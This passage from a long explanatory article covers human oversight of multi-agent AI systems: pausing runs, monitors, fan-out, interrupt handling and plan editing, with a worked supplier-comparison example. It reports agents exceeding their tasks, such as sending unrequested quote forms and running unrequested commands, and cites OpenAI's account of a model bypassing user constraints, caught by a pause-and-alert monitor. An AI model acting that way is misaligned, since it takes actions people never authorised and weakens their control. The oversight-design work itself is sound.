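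These averages come from trials in which the researchers had planted an error. At the error rates they assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and an extra check would only add time to those runs, so the real saving would be smaller. The model also counts the agent's execution time, which made up 78% of the total, as time the user loses. A consultant who does other work in the meantime loses little time when an agent repeats a step, but may lose a good deal of concentration at each interruption.

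The model's largest gap is its assumption that the user gives the right verdict at every check. People checking Magentic-UI's answers missed almost half the wrong ones, and such a miss would make the next search start after the error. Time also doesn't measure the consequences of a mistaken email reaching the client. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. In the supplier run, the model could determine how often to show the consultant prices, but step F should always have a gate.

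### Preventing problems and correcting them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to stop or correct a visible problematic action to the same degree.

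Giving people more controls was not enough, because whether they intervened also depended on recognising that a moment called for judgement. If the screen shows a quote form as just another page, a consultant has no reason to press "Pause" while price agent 2 fills it in, however large the button is. An interface could mark such moments by showing what the agent is about to send, who will receive it and whether the plan mentioned it.

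Developers already do some of this preventive work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits on agents beforehand, planned with them, monitored runs and reviewed the results. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study of real use found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. These users may be shifting their attention to when it is most needed, but they may also be running harder tasks. Either way, an interface that calls the supervisor less often has to make it easy for them to step in without being called.

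### How many agents can one person oversee?

Every interruption takes time, which limits how many agents one person can supervise. Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, who studied people controlling several robots, called this number fan-out. They estimated it from neglect time, which is how long an agent can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to put the agent back on course.

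Suppose an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes the supervisor can attend to 12 / 3 = 4 other agents. Including the first agent, that makes five:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

This leaves out the time it takes to remember what an agent was doing. If regaining context takes 2 minutes, each interaction lasts 5 minutes and fan-out falls to 12 / 5 + 1 = 3.4. The supervisor could manage three agents with some time to spare. With four, attending to every agent once would take 20 minutes, but each agent would need attention every 17 minutes, so each would wait 3 minutes per round.

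The effort of regaining context depends partly on the interface. In the Magentic-UI study, four participants found it easy to return to a task in progress and two found it difficult. Two participants suggested adding a summary of where each task stood. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, usually runs three or four coding sessions at once, though this is only one case.

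It might seem that fan-out will keep rising as agents learn to work alone for longer. But a longer run usually leaves more to review. Suppose each interaction takes 2 minutes to regain context, plus 1 minute for every 5 minutes of work the agent has done:

| Time the agent works alone | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 3.7 |
| 1 hour | 14 minutes | 5.3 |
| 8 hours | 98 minutes | 5.9 |

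Under these assumptions, fan-out stays below 6 however long the agents can run. To supervise more agents, the person has to review a smaller share of the work or review it faster, which is why the checkers and evidence displays matter.

The formula also assumes that agents need attention at evenly spaced times. If all five agents in the first example call at once, the last waits 12 minutes. Calls that arrive at random also cause waits, though usually shorter ones. A standard queueing calculation, with the same averages of 12 and 3 minutes but randomly varying times, gives an average wait of 3.7 minutes per call. The agents then work 64% of the time instead of 80%, even though the supervisor is idle for a fifth of the time. A supervisor who wants to reply promptly to urgent requests has to run fewer agents than the formula allows.

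Agents that share dependencies also violate the assumption that they are independent. If the consultant checks price agent 2 and discovers that step A missed three suppliers, web agent 3 also needs new instructions and the table agent may have to start again, so one 3-minute interaction becomes several. Dependencies can also save time, since one answer about tax could settle the same question for every price agent.

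Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the supervisor knows when the neglect time is over. It is easy to notice that a robot has stopped moving, but an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps opening pages and reporting progress, so its neglect time may have ended an hour before anyone looks.

### What an orchestrator saves and what it conceals

An orchestrator can let one person oversee far more agents than these estimates suggest, because that person no longer deals with each agent directly. If the supplier run had sixty price agents, and each needed 3 minutes of human attention after every 12 minutes of work, supervising them directly would take twelve people. An orchestrator assigns the work, retries failed steps and answers routine questions, so the consultant can treat the whole hierarchy as one agent with a long neglect time.

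The orchestrator can also combine requests. If forty price agents ask whether to include tax, the consultant needs to answer only once. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study said they would rather get several questions at once than have them spread out.

But whenever the orchestrator answers a question, it makes a decision the supervisor doesn't see. If it told the forty agents that prices with tax are fine, the consultant would receive a complete table and have no reason to suspect that anyone had asked. A single wrong answer affects every agent that receives it. If the forty agents decided separately, they would probably disagree, and the disagreement would be visible in the results. An interface could list the questions the orchestrator answered for the supervisor, starting with those that affected the most agents.

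Side effects need their own list, taken from the log, because a summary of sixty agents' work can easily leave out one email. The list can be short, since irreversible commands occurred about once in every five sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. Their patterns for detecting these commands covered coding, so a developer would have to add others for sending emails, submitting forms and placing orders. The consultant could then see that price agent 2 had contacted six suppliers, even if the orchestrator reported only that the prices were ready.

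## Pausing a run without losing its state

A list of side effects is most useful if the consultant can act on it at once. Suppose it shows at 10:14, fourteen minutes into the supplier run, that price agent 2 has sent a quote request to supplier 7. The consultant wants to prevent a request to supplier 8, but would like to keep the supplier list and the delivery records that web agent 3 is collecting. Whether that is possible depends on what the "Stop" button does. It could do any of four things:

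| Kind of stop | What happens | What remains | When the consultant might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agents stop at a safe point and wait. | The full state of the run, which can continue | To look at the prices before deciding anything |
| Cancel one action | The program rejects or aborts a single tool call. | The run, which carries on without that action | To block the request to supplier 8 |
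| Cancel the run | The agents clean up and stop for good. | Finished files and the log | To drop the comparison because the client no longer needs it |
| Kill the process | The operating system ends the program immediately. | Whatever was on disk, including half-written files | To stop an agent that responds to nothing else |

Restate, which sells software for running long processes, has separate commands for pausing, cancelling and killing. Cancelling sends a signal that the developer's code can catch and use to clean up. In the supplier run, the code might delete an unfinished table and log out of a supplier's website, but it couldn't recall a sent email. Restate gives the example of hundreds of agents that keep retrying a tool after another team has shut down the service behind it. Cancelling these agents makes more sense than pausing them, because pausing would only preserve agents that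 can't succeed.

Coding agents often have an interrupt key as well, but using it loses some of the agent's work. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a message typed while Claude Code is working waits for the running tool calls to finish, whereas an interruption discards the rest of the agent's turn. The handbook recommends interrupting only when the agent crosses a boundary, for instance by writing outside its folder. Interrupting also made sense in a case from *SWE-chat* (2026), where a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. A consultant who only wants to look at some prices would lose work unnecessarily by interrupting.

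### From the button to the last sub-agent

A pause has to travel through the whole hierarchy:

1. The interface sends the command to the program that runs the agents. The program stops calling the orchestrator's model, so the orchestrator can't assign new steps.
2. The program passes the command down the delegation tree. In the supplier run, it reaches web agents 2 and 3, then price agents 1 and 2.
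3. The program finds any background processes, such as a download that an agent started and left running.
4. Each agent finishes or aborts the tool call it has under way.
5. When an agent has no call under way, the program saves its state and reports that it has paused.

The moment in step 5 is a safe point because the log then matches what has happened outside the program. In *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a general-purpose and coding assistant, a running agent similarly takes up new instructions at its next "safe decision point".

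A pause command can be delayed or have no effect. In an ordinary message queue, it waits behind the work it is meant to stop, so it needs a separate channel. AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for teams of agents, calls a pause or resume method on each agent directly, a feature Microsoft labels experimental. If an agent's developer hasn't written that method, the call does nothing and the agent keeps working. An interface that shows "Paused" as soon as it sends the command could therefore be wrong about some agents.

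A supervisor's pause also shouldn't depend on the orchestrator's model. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, the orchestrator has a tool for interrupting its sub-agents, which helps it manage them. But if the consultant had to pause the run by messaging the orchestrator to use that tool, the model might misread the message or act on it late.

Background work is especially easy to miss. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes workflow runs, in which an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in the background. Anthropic's interrupt command reaches every active agent in a session unless the developer names one. An interrupt can pause a workflow run but doesn't end it. Anthropic tells developers to end a run early by sending a message asking the agent to stop its runs, so the model has to carry out the stop. Claude Code has a more direct control, a command that lists everything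 running in the background of a session and can stop each item.

Step 4 depends on the type of tool call. Loading a web page usually changes nothing, so the program can abort it and repeat it later. Writing a file should normally finish, because a half-written table could mislead the next agent. Submitting a form is harder to interrupt safely. If price agent 2 has pressed "Submit" and supplier 8's website hasn't answered, aborting the call only ends the wait for an answer. The supplier may already have the request, and an agent that resumes without knowing this may send it again. The program should either wait for the answer or record the outcome as unknown.

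A full pause takes as long as the slowest call that the program lets finish. Suppose each agent works independently and spends 5% of its time in calls that last more than a minute. With three agents, the chance that at least one is in such a call when the consultant presses "Pause" is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With sixty agents, it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. Large hierarchies will rarely stop at once, so the supervisor needs to see what is still running.

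### Between "pause requested" and "paused"

Twenty seconds after the consultant presses "Pause", the interface might show this:

| Agent or process | State | Last action | Available controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Paused | Assigned steps B and C | |
| Web agent 2 | Paused | Divided the suppliers between two agents | |
| Price agent 1 | Paused | Saved supplier 3's price | |
| Price agent 2 | Finishing | Submitted a form to supplier 8; no answer yet | Stop waiting and mark as unknown |
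| Web agent 3 | Finishing | Loading a page of delivery records | Abort the page |
| Download started by web agent 3 | No response | Running since 10:11 | Kill |

The label at the top should read "Pausing" until every agent has confirmed that it has stopped. The row for price agent 2 should come first, because that agent is the only one that may still affect someone outside. If the form goes through, the interface should list it as a side effect that completed after the pause request. Otherwise the consultant may assume that the button prevented the submission.

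The states have to come from the agents themselves, because other signals can mislead. OpenAI warns that a completed "wait" action by the lead agent doesn't mean the sub-agent has finished its task. An Anthropic session can be idle while one of its workflow runs is still open, because the agent that started the run may have ended its turn. If an interface displayed "idle" as "paused", dozens of agents could keep working while the user thought they had stopped.

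When users take over the browser in Magentic-UI, they see a request to tell the agent about anything they change. If they don't report a change, the agent could resume with an outdated record of the page.

### Holding step B while step C continues

Stopping everything is the safest response when the consultant doesn't know what is wrong. But it also holds up agents whose work is sound. The task graph shows which steps have to wait. The rule is to hold the faulty step and everything downstream of it, which a program can work out as follows:

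1. Mark the faulty step.
2. Mark every step that an arrow leads to from a marked step.
3. Repeat until there are no new steps to mark.
4. Pause the marked steps that are running, and don't start the others.

If B is at fault, the program marks B first, then D, E and F. No arrow leads from B to C, so web agent 3 can continue. Steps D to F haven't started, but they still need to be held, because price agent 2 might otherwise report that it has finished and the orchestrator would start the merge. OrchVis pauses only the affected branches in this way, though Zhou reports no test of how often it picks the right branches.

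The rule relies on the supervisor having found the step where the fault began. Suppose the prices are wrong because step A listed resellers as suppliers. Web agent 3 is then collecting delivery records for the wrong firms, and the consultant should pause C too. Letting C run for a few minutes while the consultant investigates would do little harm, because it only reads websites and its results are easy to discard. If web agent 3 were emailing firms to ask for references, it would be better to pause it until the consultant had checked the list. As a precaution, an interface could let a step outside the marked group continue only if its tools have no side effects.

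The rule also assumes that the arrows show every way one agent can affect another, and in many systems they don't. Anthropic's agents have separate conversations but share a sandbox, files and login credentials, and OpenAI's sub-agents share the lead agent's files. This can cause several problems:

- **Files.** Price agent 2 might pause after writing half of a shared supplier file, which web agent 3 then reads. Or it might hold a lock on the file, in which case web agent 3 waits for it even though the interface says that C is running.
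- **Budgets.** If both steps draw on one budget, web agent 3 can spend the money needed to redo the prices. A runaway price agent can also use up the budget and bring C to a halt.
- **Undeclared messages.** Pausing B doesn't remove a wrong company address that web agent 2 has already sent to web agent 3.

Developers can prevent some of this by separating the agents. OpenAI says that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes. In Claude Code, sub-agents can each work in a separate copy of a project. Members of an agent team don't get their own copies, so Anthropic advises giving each a different set of files. Where agents share files, the program could treat each logged read and write as an extra arrow. If web agent 3 has read a file that price agent 2 changed after its first mistake, the program would hold C too. This would sometimes hold a step unnecessarily, but that usually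 wastes less work than letting an error spread.

A paused step also needs a recorded reason, because it can be paused for more than one reason at once. Anthropic's workflow runs pause when a session reaches its budget and resume when someone raises or removes the limit, unless an interrupt has also paused them. If the consultant has paused the price agents because of the quote requests, for example, they shouldn't restart when a colleague adds money to the account. Each reason for a pause should stay in force until somebody clears it, and the interface should list all of them next to the step.

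### Stepping, breakpoints, timeouts and monitors

The consultant noticed the quote request at 10:14 partly by luck. Developers can also build stops that don't rely on someone watching.

| Method | What determines the moment | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping through messages | The person, who releases one message at a time | Finding a fault in a short run | Takes far too much attention for ordinary supervision |
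| Breakpoint | A point in the workflow that someone chose beforehand | Foreseeable risks, such as sending an email | Doesn't respond to surprises |
| Timeout or budget | A clock or a counter | Endless loops and runaway costs | Ignores whether the work is any good |
| Monitor | A program or model that reads the record of the run | Problems at a point nobody predicted | Misses some problems and raises false alarms |

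Epperson, Fourney and colleagues built AGDebugger (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025), which holds messages between agents in a queue so that a developer can release them one by one. In the two runs they gave participants to debug, the agents exchanged 71 and 90 messages. A developer looking for a bug might step through that many, but a consultant who did so would save little time by delegating.

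Breakpoints need less attention, but someone has to choose them in advance. Epperson and colleagues list this as a limitation of LangGraph, another framework for building agents. A breakpoint can still be useful if a general type of event triggers it. *PAUSE* (2026) gives a coding agent guidance just before its first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong. The equivalent for the purchasing consultant would be a stop before the first message to any outside company. It would have caught the request to supplier 7 even if nobody had predicted that an agent would fill in a quote form.

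Timeouts are the easiest to build, but they need to account for pauses. Suppose step B has a limit of 45 minutes and the consultant pauses it for an hour. If the clock keeps running during the pause, the program will cancel the step as soon as it resumes.

*PAUSE* describes three monitors that differ in how often they check an agent and how they respond to problems. SWE-PRM periodically reviews a coding agent's recent actions and gives it written feedback. LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect repetition, lack of progress and skipped phases, then requests advice for the agent. SICA's overseer checks the agent at intervals or after key events and can stop it. In a hierarchy, a supervisor may not learn of a problem if the advice goes only to the agent, so the interface should record the advice even when the run continues.

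OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user if it finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety limit. During limited internal use, a long-running model had taken unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed, and the company paused access to it and then built the monitor. The monitor examines the whole series of actions, because each action can look acceptable while the series leads to a result that the user would not approve. After a pause, the user reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

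OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before and that the ones they missed were of low severity. However, OpenAI was assessing its own system and gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

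Pausing suits an unreliable monitor because a false alarm only delays the run and takes up a few minutes of the user's attention. In the earlier example of a checker that flagged 5% of sound steps, about six alarms in seven were false. If each alarm cancelled the run, most cancellations would destroy good work. A monitor that only sent an alert would avoid this, but price agent 2 could contact several more suppliers before the consultant read the alert.

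### How models behave when someone interrupts them

A pause at a safe point shouldn't affect the model's reasoning. An LLM works from the record it receives with each call, so an hour's delay makes no difference if the record is unchanged. Problems can arise when the supervisor interrupts the model partway through its reasoning or adds a new fact.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how models handle interruptions on mathematics and programming problems. They recorded a model's full reasoning on each problem, replayed between 10% and 90% of it, and then inserted one of three interruptions.

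| Interruption | What the model should do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Answer immediately | After early stops on hard problems, some answers were up to ten times as long because the model continued reasoning inside them. |
| Request to hurry | Reason more briefly | On hard problems, models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. |
| Correction to the problem | Use the new information | Models often questioned the correction and kept to the original problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. |

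One remedy was to add a short text after the correction, worded as if the model had written it, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier mathematics sets but only reduced it on the harder mathematics and programming problems. With this text, one model needed at most 10% more reasoning on programming problems than it had without any correction, so continuing took much less reasoning than starting again.

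These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The main results come from three open-weight models from 2025, the largest with 24 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues could not run the same test on commercial models, whose interfaces don't allow intervention in the reasoning. Each test was a single question, with no tools or websites. A supervisor can avoid most of the problems they found by pausing between calls and adding the correction as a new message, although the correction helps only if it changes what the agent does.

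Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with agents that operate websites. They rewrote the requests for 165 tasks with known answers so that each agent started with missing, wrong or unnecessary details. About 60% of the way through the run, the user sent a message that added, corrected or withdrew details. The agent then had to finish the revised task from where it was on the website.

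When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, completed about 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. The three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. The message rarely did harm. When they received it, each model failed between one and five tasks that it had completed without the message.

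Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions is still a bottleneck, but this comparison can't measure how large it is. The uninterrupted runs never received the missing detail, so we can't tell from them how often the same agents would have succeeded with full information from the start. Some of the 45% of tasks that Opus failed were probably too hard for it anyway. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

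One of their failures would be easy to miss in a supplier run. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The old starting point stayed in the map's "From" box, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. The consultant might tell price agent 2 that the client wants 500 units instead of 100, and the agent could acknowledge the message but still read prices from a page where the quantity box shows 100. After a correction, the interface should therefore show the field or file that changed, as well as the agent's reply.

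*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes measuring this by comparing what an agent does after an intervention with a reference run that shows the intended change. The agent with the old starting point would score badly, even if it had said it accepted the correction. The paper describes this kind of control as weakly supported in current coding agents.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

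Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require a way to stop high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan, and systems that serve as safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The supplier comparison probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the same hierarchy of agents probably would if the consultant used it to rank job applicants.

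The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

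Article 14 doesn't require that a stopped system can resume, so a cancel command with proper clean-up could be enough. Killing the process might not be enough if a rejection letter had been sent to an applicant but not recorded. The Article doesn't mention sub-agents or set a time limit for stopping, but it would be hard to argue that a hierarchy had come to a halt if its sub-agents were still writing to applicants after the orchestrator had stopped.

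## Editing the plan before and during a run

Pausing the run keeps price agent 2 from contacting supplier 8 only until the consultant presses "Resume". If step B still reads "Find prices" at that point, the agent may well fill in the next quote form. To prevent that, the consultant has to change the plan. The plan editor determines how much they can change and how easily they can break something else.

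### Magentic-UI's list of steps

In Magentic-UI, the supervisor can edit the steps in the plan editor, send a message asking for a change, or request a new plan. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain-language steps so that the supervisor and the orchestrator could work from the same text. A plan written as a Python program could contain loops and conditions, but many supervisors would find it hard to read.

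Seven of the twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study edited plans before the run, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed the plan during the run, with mixed results, and three were disappointed that Magentic-UI had not incorporated their changes.

Three participants wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see. Three, including one from the first group, found it excessive to have to approve a new plan they had just asked for. An interface could address both complaints by highlighting every change and asking for approval only when the new plan contains something the supervisor did not request.

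Edits can also carry over to later runs. Magentic-UI can turn the trace of a finished task into a saved plan, which the user can edit and run again. A consultant who compares suppliers every quarter could keep a rule against using resellers' prices, but any requirement missing from the saved plan would also be missing from later runs.

Magentic-UI's list has no branches, and its steps don't state their inputs or outputs. If the consultant deletes step C because the client doesn't care about delivery, step D still requires the table agent to merge prices with delivery records, and nothing in the list marks D as broken. The table agent might leave a column empty, stop, or look for the records itself.

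### AIPOM's graph editor

A task graph can make these connections editable. *AIPOM* (Kim, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that shows a chat beside a graph of the plan. Each node contains a task, an agent, and named inputs and outputs, and arrows connect outputs to inputs. If the consultant deleted C, D would have an input with no source.

Users can edit the nodes and arrows themselves or describe a change in the chat. They can also start an edit and press "Help" to have the planner, an LLM, finish it. For example, the consultant could add a node labelled "Convert prices to euros" and let the planner choose the agent and draw the arrows. AIPOM also lets users correct a step's output by hand and rerun the later steps, which would help if only one price were wrong.

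Kim and colleagues tested the editor on plans for mathematics problems. They damaged correct plans with one change each and asked GPT-4o to repair them. On primary-school problems with a missing step, when the user added the node and the planner completed it, 94% of the repaired plans gave the right answer, compared with 71% for detailed written instructions and 68% for vague ones. On harder arithmetic problems with more complicated plans, adding the node achieved 11%, detailed instructions 20% and vague ones 6%. Direct edits scored 100% for simple repairs such as removing a wrong arrow, but in those cases the edit itself restored the correct plan.

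A pilot study with nine people from an industry research laboratory compared text and graphs. Each person reviewed four flawed plans in each of three conditions.

| Plan shown as | Form of feedback | Flawed plans accepted as correct | Right answers after feedback | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Written | 8 of 36 | 29 of 36 | 174 s |
| Graph | Written | 4 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 150 s |
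| Graph | Edits to the graph | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 155 s |

The graph seems to have helped people notice flaws, since missing arrows are easy to see. The improvement in final answers is only two or three plans out of 36, which could be chance. Every plan was flawed, so the study can't show whether people with a graph editor would also make unnecessary changes to correct plans.

### Three choices in AMBIPOM

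AMBIPOM, the successor to AIPOM, adds ways to edit a selected part of the plan. He and colleagues describe every edit by three choices:

- **Mode.** The user changes the graph directly or writes feedback for the planner.
- **Scope.** The change applies to the whole plan or to a selected part.
- **Level.** The user makes a single edit, such as adding an arrow, or a larger one that combines several, such as merging steps, splitting a step or replanning a section.

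Mode and scope determine how AMBIPOM produces the new plan:

| Kind of edit | Update rule |
|---|---|
| Direct edit | P′ = apply_ops(P, Δ) |
| Written feedback on the whole plan | P′ = planner(P, Δ) |
| Written feedback on a selected part | P′ = planner(S, Δ) ⊕ (P ∖ S) |

P is the current plan, P′ is the new one, and Δ is the edit or the feedback. S is the selected part of P, P ∖ S is the rest, and ⊕ joins the two back together.

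When the user edits the plan directly, a program makes exactly the change they specified. When the user gives feedback on the whole plan, the LLM may rewrite any step, including those the user was happy with. If the feedback is on a selected part, the LLM rewrites only that part, and the program reconnects it to the rest of the plan.

AMBIPOM's auto-merge and auto-split are a compromise between the first and last rules. The user selects the steps and chooses the operation, the LLM generates the new nodes and connections, and the program applies them to the graph.

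### Splitting the price search

Suppose the consultant wants two agents to share step B. In the plan, B takes the input "suppliers" from A and sends the output "prices" to D, which also takes "delivery_records" from C. The consultant selects B and writes, "Split this between two agents, with six suppliers each."

Here S contains only B, and P ∖ S contains A, C, D, E and F. Whatever the planner returns has to accept "suppliers" and produce "prices", because A and D won't change. It could return any of the following:

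| New steps | What D receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 find six prices each, and B3 combines them into "prices" | All twelve prices | The plan works. |
| B1 produces "prices_1" and B2 produces "prices_2" | Nothing called "prices" | D can't run. |
| B1 produces "prices_1" and B2 produces "prices" | Six prices | D runs, but the table lacks half the prices. |

AMBIPOM checks whether the inputs and outputs at the edge of the selection still match the rest of the plan. This check would reject the second version, but the third would pass if the check only compared names. Checking the data during the run could catch the error in the third version, because twelve suppliers go into the price search and only six prices come out.

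He and colleagues recommend showing the affected nodes and arrows before applying an edit, and warning about unconnected steps and mismatched inputs. The consultant would also benefit from seeing which unchanged steps use the edited output.

### More editing tools, but no better plans

He and colleagues tested two versions of AMBIPOM with 13 participants, all from one laboratory. Each participant answered four questions with each version, and the order of the versions varied between participants. The basic version offered direct edits and feedback on the whole plan. The full version added feedback on a selected part, as well as merging and splitting. Participants received flawed plans for questions such as the average number of chapters in a book series, and had to repair each plan and get the right answer.

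| Measure | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37 of 52 | 33 of 52 |
| Plan quality, from 0 to 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Time per task | 8.2 min | 8.3 min |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph, from 1 to 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier but did not improve the plans. With so few people, a difference of four answers could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that the tools did harm. Almost all the plans scored close to the maximum for quality, which left little room for improvement. The basic version already let people make any change, though more slowly, so the hard part was probably knowing what to change and checking that the change worked.

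Participants chose editing tools partly based on what each tool might break. One compared rewriting the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that it could ruin parts that already worked. Nobody named manual graph editing as their favourite method, but participants often used it to tidy up after the planner made a larger change. Seven of the 13 preferred auto-merge and auto-split for changes to the plan's structure.

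Ten participants reviewed and cleaned up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. Running early had little downside for them because the agents only searched the web and did calculations. The consultant could also run steps A to E to see what goes wrong, as long as none of those steps has an unexpected side effect and an approval gate holds step F.

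In 169 of the 178 written messages, users told the planner what to do, for example to split a step or use another step's output. In the other nine, they described a problem and left the planner to find a solution. Most users had therefore diagnosed the fault before writing. The consultant might not be able to do this. They may notice that the prices look too high without knowing that step B needs an instruction about tax, and an interface could invite them to report only that the prices look too high.

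Early in their sessions, participants often checked intermediate results, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so fatigue is a likely cause. He and colleagues also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first measures trust in LLMs' information generally and the second measures trust in auto-merge and auto-split. The decline in checking is more worrying for a supervisor because it was observed in participants' behavior rather than self-reported.

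### Rewriting the whole plan or only a part

Whole-plan rewriting did best when He and colleagues tested the planner itself (GPT-4o), although participants' fear of it seems reasonable. The researchers took 200 correct plans and made 1,150 damaged versions, each with feedback explaining how to undo the damage. For example, they merged two steps and then asked the planner to split them again.

For the mathematics problems, the study also ran the repaired plans and checked the answers. It compared four methods: the planner could rewrite the whole plan, rewrite only the selected part, rewrite the selected part with the full plan in view, or write a sequence of graph edits for a program to apply.

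| Repair needed | Whole plan | Selected part | Selected part, full plan in view | Sequence of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Change a step's description | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Change a step's agent | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| Merge steps that run in sequence | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.370 |
| Merge steps that run in parallel | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
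| Average | 0.840 | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.553 |

The figures are the share of repaired plans that gave the right answer. Whole-plan rewriting might have scored even higher if the agents carrying out the steps had been more reliable. When it changed a step's agent, the resulting plans were almost identical to the correct ones, but 14% of the answers were still wrong.

The other three methods left almost all the remaining steps unchanged, which became a weakness when a repair affected the connections between steps. In the selected-part method, the planner received only the selection and the inputs and outputs at its edges. He and colleagues withheld the rest of the plan because they expected extra material to distract the planner and cause more formatting errors. But this means the planner can't account for how other steps will use its output. If the consultant asks for a currency conversion in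 step B, the planner can't check whether D already converts the prices.

Showing the full plan raised average accuracy from 0.545 to 0.657. It also reduced the number of revised parts that the program couldn't reconnect from 28 to 16 of 1,150, so withholding the plan appears to have been a mistake. Accuracy was still well below 0.840, so missing context can explain only part of the gap. Without the full plan, average accuracy fell to 0.187 when the planner was allowed to change the inputs and outputs at the edge of the selection.

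The feedback differed in wording as well as scope. Instructions for the whole plan identified steps by number, while those for a selected part referred only to the selection. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap.

Edit sequences also failed because each edit depends on the ones before it. To insert a currency conversion between B and D, the planner has to add the new step, delete the arrow from B to D, and draw arrows from B to the new step and from the new step to D. If it omits the arrow from the new step to D, D has no prices, and if it leaves the old arrow in place, D may use unconverted prices. When the planner rewrites the whole plan, it produces all the steps and arrows together, so it can fit them to one another.

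The program couldn't apply 53 of the 250 edit sequences, and the average of 0.553 leaves these out. Counting them as failures would lower the average to about 0.44. An edit sequence still makes a wrong change easier for a supervisor to trace, because it lists every change.

Whole-plan rewriting left between 97.3% and 100% of the steps it should not have changed intact, depending on the type of repair. The risk is small in a six-step plan, but one unrequested change could alter the recipient of the email. Direct edits would be sensible for changing a step's wording or agent, and whole-plan rewriting for changing the plan's structure, with every difference highlighted before the supervisor accepts.

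He and colleagues also tested 51 plans with naturally occurring faults, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had GPT-5.4 play the user. Feedback on the whole plan led to a right answer for 20 of them, and feedback on a selected part did so for only one. Many of the plans had several connected faults, so no single part contained the whole problem. The simulated user also had to find the faulty part first, and a human supervisor would face the same difficulty.

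Faults of this kind are becoming rarer. On the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 that the program couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5. A supervisor with a current planner will probably spend less time repairing arrows and more time adding facts or preferences that the planner couldn't know. The benchmark provides little evidence about that kind of edit, because its correct plans were fixed in advance.

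### Changing the rest of the plan during a run

An edit during the run has to preserve the work the agents have already done. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface built around this requirement. Plover supervises only one agent, which operates a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, but its treatment of plans would also suit a hierarchy.

Plover divides a plan into completed and pending steps, and only the pending steps can change. The planner can revise one pending step, a short series of them or all of them. A user requests a revision by editing the plan, writing an instruction or drawing on a screenshot. Drawing helps when a screen has several similar buttons. Plover can also propose a recovery step when the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen hardly changes.

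Plover shows the proposed plan next to the current one, with a short summary of the differences, and waits for the user to accept it. Suppose the consultant has paused the affected steps, C has finished, and the consultant writes, "Use only published prices and don't submit any forms." The comparison might look like this:

| Step | Current plan | Proposed plan |
|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | Complete |
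| B | Find prices | Find published prices; submit no forms; leave missing prices blank |
| C | Complete | Complete |
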